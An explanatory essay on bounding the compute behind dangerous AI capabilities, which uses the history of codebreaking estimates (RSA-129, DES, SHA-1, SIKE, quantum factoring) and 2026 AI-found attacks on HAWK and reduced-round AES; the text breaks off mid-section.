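# How much compute a dangerous AI capability needs, and how reliable the estimates are

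## What it means to bound the compute behind a dangerous capability

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does. It has become the usual measure of an AI project's size because developers have made their models more capable largely by using more of it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Researchers therefore try to estimate how much compute an AI system would need to do something dangerous, such as break a cipher that protects bank transfers or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Some laws now attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and some proposed treaties would cap the amount.

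These estimates are either upper bounds, which give the most compute a task could need, or lower bounds, which give the least. Much of the confusion about them comes from the word "compute", which can mean the calculation used to build an AI system, the calculation the system performs when someone uses it, or the calculation in the attack it helps carry out. These amounts can differ by many powers of ten.

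### Counting operations

The standard unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measure its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

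Researchers estimate the number of operations in a large language model's training run with a short rule rather than counting them one by one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the rule from the way such models work. A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These are two operations per parameter, so a forward pass for one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP.

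Training adds a pass in the other direction. The model predicts the next token, the computer measures the error, and then it works back through the layers to find out how to change each parameter. This requires two sets of results: how the error depends on the parameters, and how it depends on the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Each set costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text the training compute C is

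C ≈ 6 × N × D

Brown, Mann and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The rule puts the training compute at 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A single A100 running at full speed would need about 32 years to do that much computation.

The rule leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, because that compute grows with the length of the text. Brown and colleagues put it below 10 percent of the total for the models of their day. The omission is also small in at least one much larger case, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For that model, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from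 a detailed count. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for these N must count only the active parameters.

Secrecy causes far larger errors than the formula does. When a company publishes neither N nor D, outsiders multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed that the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put that share at 20 to 60 percent. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, gives 90 percent ranges for the group's compute estimates. The ranges extend a factor of 3 either way when the developer reports the details, and a factor of 31 when the estimate depends on guesses about hardware and duration, as it does for GPT-4.

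### Building a system, running it, and the attack itself

Running a trained model takes only the forward pass, so generating T tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2 × N × T FLOP (*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2025). For GPT-3, that is 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 3.5 × 10^14 for a thousand-token answer. Training GPT-3 took as much compute as generating about 900 million such answers.

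Newer training methods make this distinction less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model runs inference during training to write many trial answers, and the training process reinforces whatever led to the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write each trial token, another for a reference model to evaluate it, and the usual 6N for the update. The total is 10N when the reference model is the same size. Models that reason at length also use more compute on every answer, which Erben and colleagues list among the reasons why training compute has become a weaker guide to what a system can do.

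Neither number measures how much calculation an attack takes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case in which all three quantities differ. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign messages that anyone can check with a matching public key, and an attacker who works out the secret key can forge signatures. HAWK is a candidate in a US government competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and nobody relies on it yet.

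The computationally demanding step in attacking HAWK is finding the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. By a common rule of thumb, one such search takes 2^(0.292β) steps, where β is the dimension of the search. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers set as a challenge, the best earlier attack needed β = 211, or about 2^62 steps. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, shows that a new attack exploiting a symmetry of the lattice reduces β to 129, or about 2^38 steps. These steps are not FLOP, and no formula based on N and D gives their number.

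The compute and labor needed to discover a method are also separate from the compute needed to execute it. Anthropic estimates that discovering the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model usage. The Hacker News (2026) reports that executing it takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, or about 355 core-hours per key. An attacker has to discover the method only once, or not at all if someone else publishes it, but has to execute it for every key.

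Discovery can take much less compute than training. In a companion project, Mythos Preview generated a billion tokens while searching for better attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. If the model had a trillion active parameters (an illustrative figure, since Anthropic's post gives none), generating those tokens would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

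Formal definitions of security often leave out the compute needed to discover an attack. They depend on whether a fast attack program exists, even if no one is able to write it. For example, a program might be fast only because it contains a long table of precomputed values, and working out that table could take more compute than a plain attack. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) describes attacks like this that count as taking fewer than the conventional 2^128 operations under the standard definitions, though using them would take much more work. The paper argues that the set of algorithms that run in a given time is a poor model of the set that an attacker can carry out.

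### One example against every possible method

One working example is enough to prove an upper bound. Straznickas and Weis generated two HAWK-256 public keys with the designers' software, recovered the secret keys, and checked that the recovered keys produced valid signatures. This shows that a single server is enough to recover a HAWK-256 key.

An attack that nobody can run in practice can also establish an upper bound, but the bound is only as reliable as the argument that the attack works. Mythos Preview's attack on AES covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and assumes that the attacker can get 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted, far more than anyone could obtain. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the attack was correct.

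A lower bound has to hold for every method, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians can sometimes prove such a bound without listing the possible methods. For example, finding the largest of n different numbers by comparing them in pairs takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because every number except the largest must lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser.

Nobody has an argument that strong for the ciphers in everyday use. Cryptographers instead rate a scheme by the best known attack on it. By convention, a scheme has n-bit security if that attack takes 2^n steps, as LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a Computationally Infeasible Attack* explains. A security level is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed to break the scheme, but users treat it as a lower bound because they assume the experts who looked for a faster attack would have found one if it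 existed.

That assumption deserves some weight, and how much depends on who looked and how hard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. AES has had 25 years of scrutiny, and Anthropic's first model runs against it ended with a report that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher told the model to look for new ideas and kept pressing when it returned to simple ones. Later runs produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on seven-round AES. If the work had stopped after the first runs, their failure would have counted as further evidence for a bound that was wrong.

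A better attack could lower the new HAWK figures, just as one lowered the old ones. For HAWK-512, a larger version, the designers estimated that recovering a key would take 2^150 elementary logic operations. Counting operations the same way, Straznickas and Weis prove that 2^108 is enough and estimate less rigorously that about 2^81 would be. They leave open whether further structure in the lattice permits an attack with even fewer operations.

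A bound also depends on what its author chooses to count. Measured in the steps used above, the gain on HAWK-256 is a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million. Measured in logic operations, the attack shrinks from 2^74 to 2^52, a factor of about 4 million. Neither count includes fetching data from memory. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* proposes multiplying the number of hardware components by the time the attack occupies them, so memory counts even while idle, and an attack that needs few operations can still score high.

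### Capability-based bounds and algorithmic cost bounds

Everything so far about ciphers concerns algorithmic cost bounds, which are limits on the number of operations that an algorithm, or every algorithm, needs to solve a defined problem. These bounds concern the fewest operations with which any algorithm can solve the problem. Forecasts and laws about AI mostly rely on capability-based bounds, which are limits on the compute needed to train or run an AI system that can do a given task. For training, such a bound concerns the smallest amount of compute that can produce a system that passes some test of the task.

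| | Algorithmic cost bound | Capability-based bound |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranges over | Every algorithm that solves the problem | Every mix of model design, data, training method, prompts and tools |
| Unit | Operations in the calculation | FLOP to train or run the system |
| Evidence for an upper bound | One algorithm that works | One system that passes the test |
| Evidence for a lower bound | A proof, or a record of failed attempts | Trends across known systems, or a record of failures |
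| What overturns a lower bound | A cheaper algorithm, or an error in the proof | A cheaper system, or better use of an existing one |

Capability-based lower bounds are the weakest entry in this table. Nobody can prove one, because nobody has a mathematical description of all the ways to build an AI system. A system may also have a capability that its testers fail to bring out, as shown by the AES runs, which changed the prompts without changing the model's training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve a system as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Better algorithms and data also reduce the training compute that a fixed capability requires, several-fold a year by the estimates in an Epoch AI newsletter post, so even a correct lower bound goes out of date.

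The upper bounds are firmer, but they depend on counting all the compute involved. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Three percent is a fair upper bound for a developer who already has BERT, but a developer starting from nothing also needs the compute to train BERT.

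HAWK shows how the two kinds of bound interact. Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK with access to the published literature, tools for running computations, and occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The compute Anthropic used to train the model is therefore an upper bound on the training compute needed to find a better attack on HAWK with that much help. A smaller model might lower this capability-based bound at any time. The attack itself lowered the algorithmic bound from 2^62 to 2^38.

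No amount of training lets a model break a cipher in fewer operations than the most efficient possible algorithm needs. But for most ciphers nobody knows that minimum, and a capable model can find an algorithm that shows it is lower than people thought. Others can then use the algorithm without the model. Anthropic released its HAWK code, for example, so recovering a HAWK-256 key now takes a suitable server and no AI system. A limit on training compute might have delayed the discovery, but it would not stop people from using the published program.

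### When a capability counts as dangerous

A test needs a specific task, and "something dangerous" is too vague to be one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a usable definition: a capability is dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill does not qualify by itself. By this standard, the HAWK attack is not a dangerous capability today, because nobody has deployed the scheme it targets and so it offers no path to harm. The same skill could be dangerous if applied to a cipher in use.

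Under this definition, whether a capability is dangerous depends on who is using it. A state laboratory already has the staff, equipment and materials that a lone novice lacks, so the same model may remove the last obstacle for one and make no difference to the other. CSIS therefore wants an evaluation to name the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the physical constraints that remain.

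If these are left open, the bound is vague too, because nobody can tell which systems pass. For example, the compute AI needs to "help make a virus" depends on which task is meant. CSIS describes one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, with 153 participants, that found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The model in the first study passes if the task is to help a novice write the protocol, so its training compute is an upper bound for that task. For helping a novice finish the laboratory work, the trial gives no upper bound, and its null result is only weak evidence for a lower one.

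A compute bound makes sense only for a step that calculation can accomplish, such as helping a state that already has a nuclear industry to arrange its centrifuges. No amount of compute would let an ordinary person build a nuclear weapon, because an AI system can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material.

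## Estimates of the cost of breaking codes, 1977 to 2026

Codebreaking depends on calculation more than most dangerous tasks do. An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message needs only a method and enough computing time. Cryptographers have published estimates of that time since the 1970s. In several cases somebody later carried out the attack, so we can compare the estimate with the outcome.

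Each estimate, like each security level, reflects only the best attack its author knew. Faster hardware reduces the time and money an attack takes but not the number of operations. A better algorithm reduces the number of operations for every scheme that depends on the same problem. Sometimes an attacker can avoid the hard problem altogether by exploiting a mathematical structure that the scheme's designers overlooked.

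### RSA-129

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA cipher at MIT in 1977. Each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor the number into those primes can read the user's messages. In his August 1977 Scientific American column, *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years*, Martin Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring the product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10^16) with the best algorithm and the fastest computers of the day. The column also offered $100 to the first reader to decode a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, which became known as RSA-129.

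A team of volunteers won the prize in 1994. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, their paper by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, tries to reconstruct Rivest's estimate. He had assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and find the remainder after dividing by a third, all in one nanosecond. In 40 quadrillion years it would do this 1.3 × 10^33 times. Rivest could not recall the source of that count, but Atkins and colleagues suspect Pollard's rho method, probably the fastest method in 1977 with a published running time. To find a prime p, it needs about 2√p rounds of two multiplications each. For a 63-digit prime, that is at most 4 × √(10^63), or about 1.3 × 10^32 multiplications. Rivest's figure is ten times larger, so he may have miscounted the zeros.

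The team used the quadratic sieve, a later method that searches for p indirectly. It looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n, the number to factor. Then n divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y), and about half the time x − y has one of the secret primes as a factor.

For n = 1649, dividing 41² by n leaves 32, and dividing 43² by n leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by n leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by n. The difference 114 − 80 = 34 shares the factor 17 with 1649, which is 17 × 97.

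To factor RSA-129, the team collected 8.4 million such relations, using a list of 524,339 small primes. About 600 people ran the search on more than 1,600 machines for nearly 220 days. A parallel computer then spent 45 hours looking for combinations of relations that produced squares, and the fourth combination the team tried gave the factors.

Atkins and colleagues estimate that the whole job took 4,000 to 6,000 mips-years. One mips-year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions per second. They rate Rivest's imaginary machine at about 3 million mips, which makes his estimate 1.2 × 10^23 mips-years, about 2 × 10^19 times too high.

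Better algorithms account for all of that error, since the volunteers' machines together averaged about 8,000 mips, roughly 1/360 of the speed Rivest had assumed. Faster hardware did make the attack feasible, because a one-mips minicomputer from 1977 would have needed about 5,000 years for the same computation. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Atkins and colleagues imagined running another new algorithm, the elliptic curve method, on the machine Rivest had assumed. It would have a fair chance of finishing in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he estimated.

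Rivest's figure was out of date within a year. The inventors' own 1978 paper on RSA used the running time of a newer algorithm, given by the formula

L(n) = exp(√(ln n × ln ln n))

For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 operations, roughly 10^15 times fewer than the 1977 count. The formula is too crude to give exact counts, but it was already far closer to the truth. Gardner had warned his readers that the inventors had no proof that a fast factoring algorithm was impossible, though they thought one extremely unlikely.

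### DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, prompted a dispute about the hardware needed to break it. DES has a 56-bit key, so an attacker can try all 2^56, or 7.2 × 10^16, possible keys. Whitfield Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls first estimating that a machine that could do this in a week would cost $650 million. After he and Martin Hellman worked on the design, the estimate fell to $20 million for a machine that would take a day.

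Diffie and Hellman's machine would have had a million chips, each testing a million keys per second. At 10^12 keys per second, searching every DES key would take 20 hours, and finding a key would take 10 hours on average. Diffie presented the design at a government workshop in August 1976. According to Meissner (1976), *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, the workshop participants estimated that a similar machine would cost $72 million, would not be available before 1990 and had a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. Chips with the required speed, density, power use and price did not yet exist. Diffie and Hellman wanted keys of 128 to 256 bits, but some industry participants replied that DES was already close to the most that one chip could hold.

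In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could break DES. According to the EFF, the machine tested 88 billion keys per second and found a key in 56 hours. That was somewhat lucky, because it had covered only a quarter of the keys. A full search would have taken nine and a half days. Six months later, the EFF (1999) reported that its machine and a worldwide network of computers had together tested 240 billion keys per second and found another key in under 23 hours.

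The EFF machine tested about seven times as many keys per second per dollar as the Diffie–Hellman design, before adjusting for inflation. Diffie and Hellman had expected the cost of finding a key to fall a hundredfold in ten years, from $5,000 to $50, so their $20 million price was probably too low for the 1970s. The comparison slightly understates the improvement, because most of the EFF machine's budget went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*.

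Algorithms contributed nothing here, because the EFF machine still tried keys one at a time. Cryptographers found two cleverer attacks on DES in the early 1990s, but *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1993) reports that each needs 2^47 message blocks encrypted with the same key. That is about a petabyte of data, whereas a key search needs only a block or two. One of the attacks also requires the attacker to choose the messages.

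The DES estimates were upper bounds, and the EFF confirmed that attacks of this kind were practical. US officials had given reassurances that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to break a single message, but they were wrong.

### SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-1, a US standard from 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Digital signature schemes sign the fingerprint rather than the file, so an attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision) can have someone sign one and then substitute the other. Brute force finds a collision after about 2^80 attempts. The exponent is half of 160 because any two of the fingerprints may match. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

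Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) described an attack on SHA-1 that needs fewer than 2^69 attempts. It uses pairs of messages that differ in a few bits. SHA-1 mixes each block of a message into its result over 80 steps, and the attacker picks the bits so that later differences cancel each earlier one within five steps. A first pair of blocks leaves a small difference in the result, and a second pair removes it.

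Bruce Schneier (2005), in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, responded with a saying he attributed to the US National Security Agency: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." By 2013 the estimated number of SHA-1 computations needed for an attack had fallen to 2^61. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, produced two PDF files with different visible contents and the same fingerprint. The work took 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, equivalent to about 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 100 years on one graphics processor.

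This attack took four times as much computation as the theory had predicted. Stevens and colleagues say the estimate left out the lower efficiency of graphics processors and the losses from spreading the job over several data centers. They also found the second pair of blocks much harder to construct than the literature suggested. Estimates for attacks that no one has carried out can therefore be somewhat too low, even though the long-term trend in estimates is downward.

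The number of operations needed to find a SHA-1 collision fell from 2^80 to 2^63 because of structure visible in the published design. SHA-1 spreads each message over its 80 steps by a linear rule, so an attacker can calculate exactly how a difference will spread. Exploiting this took more than a decade of better algorithms, so it is hard to separate the effect of the design's structure from that of the algorithms. Hardware did not reduce the number of operations, but it determined when 2^63 of them became affordable. In 2012 Schneier estimated that a collision would cost $700,000 by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018. By 2015, researchers using rented graphics processors expected to pay $75,000 to $120,000.

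Published estimates also leave out attacks that governments keep secret. Stevens and colleagues mention Flame, espionage malware discovered in 2012. Its makers used a then-secret attack on MD5, an older hash function, to forge a signature.

### SIKE

SIKE was meant to replace schemes such as RSA once quantum computers could break them. Its security depends on elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and on isogenies, which are maps between such curves that preserve addition. Each party chooses a secret isogeny that starts at a public curve and publishes the curve where it ends.

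The best general attack on the scheme worked from both curves to meet in the middle. Castryck and Decru put the number of steps at the fourth root of p, the prime that sets the size of the scheme. For SIKEp434, where p has 434 bits, that is about 2^108. The designers intended SIKEp434 to be roughly as strong as AES with a 128-bit key, according to NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*.

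On July 5, 2022, the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant schemes. Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, reported breaking the SIKEp434 version of the scheme in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. They later cut the time to about ten minutes.

The weakness was that each party, to agree on a key, also had to publish where its secret isogeny sends certain points. The general attack made no use of those points. Castryck and Decru combined them with a theorem about pairs of elliptic curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed the scheme. The theorem lets the attacker check a guess about a small piece of the secret isogeny, and so recover it piece by piece.

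Larger keys gave almost no protection against the new attack. Moving from SIKEp434 to SIKEp751 multiplies the computation needed for the older attack by 2^79. For the new attack, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, lists less than an hour for SIKEp434 and about 20 hours for SIKEp751. The new attack did not depend on faster hardware, since a personal computer from 2011, when researchers first proposed the underlying scheme, could have run it.

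| Target | Published cost | Achieved cost | Ratio | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 1.2 × 10^23 mips-years (1977) | 4,000–6,000 mips-years (1994) | about 2 × 10^19 | Better algorithms |
| DES | $20 million for 10^12 keys per second (1976–77) | Under $250,000 for 8.8 × 10^10 keys per second (1998) | about 7, per dollar | Faster hardware |
| SHA-1 | 2^80 hash computations | 2^63.1 hash computations (2017) | about 10^5 | Structure in the design, exploited by better algorithms |
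| SIKEp434 | about 2^108 steps | about 2^43 processor cycles (2022) | at least 4 × 10^19 | Unnoticed structure |

The units differ between rows, so the ratios are only rough. The SIKE ratio is a minimum because each step of the older attack takes many processor cycles. Even so, the two largest errors came from mathematics and were much larger than the one from hardware. Hardware trends are also easier to forecast. In 1976 engineers could debate the price of a chip in 1990, but nobody could have predicted when Kani's theorem would be used against SIKE, which did not yet exist.

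### Estimates for quantum computers

RSA still protects much of the world's internet traffic, as do elliptic-curve schemes, which use elliptic curves differently from SIKE. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break both efficiently. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers plan to build each reliable "logical" qubit out of hundreds or thousands of physical ones. Estimates of what an attack requires usually give the number of physical qubits, which determines how large a machine the attacker must build.

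Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048, which uses a common key size of 2,048 bits, would take 20 million qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Both papers assume the same hardware: a flat grid in which each qubit interacts with its neighbors, one error per thousand operations, and an error-correction cycle of one microsecond.

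Part of the reduction came from a method that three French researchers, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, published in 2024. It factors an n-bit number with slightly more than n/2 logical qubits. Many researchers had assumed that at least n were necessary, because the computer seemed to need a register that could hold the whole number. The method instead works with many small remainders and adds them up approximately. The 2024 version required 2 trillion Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the resources such a computation uses, and Gidney reduced that to 6.5 billion.

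He also reduced the number of physical qubits needed for storage. At its peak, his algorithm uses 1,409 logical qubits, of which 1,280 are idle. A denser error-correcting code stores each idle qubit in 430 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 for an active one. Including the working area, the total is 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million.

The estimated number of qubits fell by a factor of about 22, while the total work fell by only about a third. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and 897,864 qubits running for the five days that Gidney calculates is about 107 million. The number of qubits is probably the more important figure for predicting when an attack will become possible.

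Elliptic-curve schemes use shorter keys than RSA, and a smaller quantum computer can break them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google researchers, estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin. An earlier estimate, for a different type of hardware, was about 9 million. The attack would take 18 to 23 minutes, or 9 to 12 if the attacker completed the first half of the calculation in advance. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment while it was still pending.

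Babbush and colleagues kept the attack secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets others confirm the size of their quantum circuit without seeing it. The proof covers the most resource-intensive subroutine, which they checked on 9,000 random inputs. It does not cover the conversion from logical to physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about the hardware.

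All of these figures are upper bounds, and there is good reason to expect them to fall. Babbush and colleagues note that quantum attacks on elliptic curves have been studied less than quantum factoring, so the algorithms may have more room to improve. Gidney saw no way to cut his figure tenfold without changing the hardware assumptions. Less than a year later, an estimate for an architecture called Pinnacle, which relies on different assumptions, put RSA-2048 at fewer than 100,000 qubits. That machine would run for nearly a month and would need connections between distant qubits, which Babbush and colleagues consider much harder to build. Gidney supports a draft NIST plan to disallow vulnerable systems after 2035. He does not predict a large enough machine by 2030, but he does not want security to depend on progress being slow.

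### Estimates that held

Famous failures give a skewed picture because accurate estimates rarely make news. Forecasts of the compute needed for factoring have done well when the algorithm was known and the number was only slightly larger than the last one factored. A 116-digit number took about 400 mips-years with the quadratic sieve. Researchers used the growth of L(n) to predict 950 mips-years for a 120-digit number, which took 825. The same method gave 4,200 for RSA-129, at the low end of the 4,000 to 6,000 that Atkins and colleagues reported.

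They then looked ahead to 512-bit RSA keys, which were in common use at the time. The quadratic sieve would need at least 500,000 mips-years, but they suspected that its day was over. A newer algorithm, the number field sieve, has a running time of roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

The cube root makes this grow more slowly than L(n). Atkins and colleagues expected that an organization with a few million dollars could use it to factor a 512-bit key in a few months. In 1999 a team did so in 5.2 months with 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer, according to Richard Clayton. The work took about 8,000 mips-years, a sixtieth of the minimum for the old algorithm.

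The number field sieve has set the records for numbers of this kind ever since, and the computation required has followed its formula fairly closely. In 2019 and 2020 one team factored numbers of 240 and 250 digits with the same software. By the formula, the larger number should have needed about 2.7 times as much computation, and it needed 3 times as much, 2,700 core-years (years of work for one processor core) against 900. The 232-digit record of 2009, described in Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, took about 2,000 core-years. The 240-digit number should have been about twice as hard but took less than half as many core-years, so better software and processors together gained a modest factor of about five over the decade.

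A better method could still make the formula irrelevant, as the number field sieve did to L(n).

The longer keys that Diffie and Hellman wanted have also held up against exhaustive search. AES, which replaced DES, has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. At the speed of the EFF machine, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^20 years. A 2011 attack on the full ten-round cipher takes 2^126.1 encryptions, which saves a factor of about four. Mythos Preview made much larger gains in 2026, but against a version with seven rounds.

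### The thermodynamic limit

Physics seems to offer a firmer guarantee. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Suppose that a computer erases just one bit for each key it tries. To run through all the 256-bit keys, it must release at least

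2^256 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 3 × 10^56 joules

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would use the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years. Cooling the computer to the temperature of deep space would reduce the energy needed by a factor of about 100, but that would still be the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^20 years.

For 128-bit keys, the same calculation gives 10^18 joules, or about three days of the world's electricity consumption. These keys are protected from exhaustive search because real computers use far more energy per key than Landauer's minimum. That minimum applies only when a computer erases information, so reversible computers, which in principle erase almost nothing, could avoid most of this energy use. A quantum search of 256-bit keys would take about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256.

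More importantly, the calculation assumes that the attacker tries every key. In 2009 cryptographers published an attack on full AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 steps. The attack is impractical because the attacker must obtain messages encrypted under several keys that are related in a known way, but Landauer's limit does not rule it out.

The argument would also have wrongly implied that RSA-129 was safe. Its smaller factor has 64 digits, and about 2 × 10^61 primes are smaller than that factor. Trying them one by one, at Landauer's minimum energy for each, would take the Sun's entire output for almost six million years. The volunteers factored RSA-129 in 1994 using spare time on office workstations, because the quadratic sieve does not search through those primes.

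## Faster attacks on ciphers found by AI models in 2026

Until recently, only human mathematicians found the better algorithms and overlooked structure that showed the older estimates were wrong. In 2026, AI models began to find them too. Anthropic's models found attacks on the HAWK signature scheme, and on weakened versions of several ciphers, that need less computation than previously published attacks. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on.

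None of the attacks published so far threatens a system in use. They matter for compute estimates because finding better attacks now takes much less effort with AI.

### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK depends on the lattice isomorphism problem. Two lattices are isomorphic if one is a rotated copy of the other, and the problem is to find the rotation. The public key describes a rotated copy of a very simple lattice, and the secret key amounts to the rotation that turns it back into the simple one. Finding the rotation would be easy in two or three dimensions, but HAWK's lattices have hundreds.

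Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry that makes the search smaller. Such a symmetry, called an automorphism, is a movement that maps a lattice exactly onto itself, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Every lattice has a trivial automorphism, which swaps each point with the point directly opposite and doesn't help an attacker. Cryptographers had already proved that efficiently finding a nontrivial one would permit an attack. According to Anthropic, they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find.

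Such a symmetry helps because it makes part of the lattice redundant. Roughly speaking, if a wallpaper pattern is the same on both sides of a line, only one side needs studying. The attack used this redundancy to cut the search for HAWK-256 from 211 dimensions to 129.

The attack still takes exponential time. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of steps by about 1.22 (2^0.292), according to the usual rule of thumb for lattice searches. The symmetry reduces the number of dimensions but does not change this factor. The attack on HAWK-n now requires a search in n/2 + 1 dimensions, which takes about 2^38 steps for HAWK-256, 2^75 for HAWK-512 and 2^150 for HAWK-1024. Doubling the key size therefore roughly squares the number of steps, whereas larger keys gave SIKE almost no protection against the attack that broke it.

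Anthropic's announcement gives the work needed for the earlier attack on HAWK-256 as 2^64, compared with 2^62 steps in the technical paper by Straznickas and Weis. The designers meant people to use the HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 versions. Attacking HAWK-512 now takes 2^108 elementary logic operations, down from 2^150, and attacking HAWK-1024 takes 2^182, down from 2^288. Anthropic describes attacks on both as still impractical.

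The discovery still ended HAWK's candidacy. Its designers could have restored the intended security by doubling the key size, but that would have reduced the scheme's efficiency, which was its main attraction. They withdrew it from the US competition on July 29, a day after Anthropic published the attack, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. HAWK had been the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates in the third round, The Hacker News reports.

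Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers the result very meaningful. He writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks this kind of work suits AI. If he is right, the schemes most at risk are those with weaknesses that experts could have found with existing tools but never had time to look for. Green also notes that the attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardizing, because Falcon depends on a different hard problem.

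### Weakened versions of AES and LEA

Ciphers such as AES scramble a message by repeating the same operation in rounds, and each additional round makes the scrambling harder to undo. Cryptographers learn how much security margin a cipher has by attacking versions with fewer rounds. AES-128 has ten rounds, and Mythos Preview improved on the best attack against a seven-round version.

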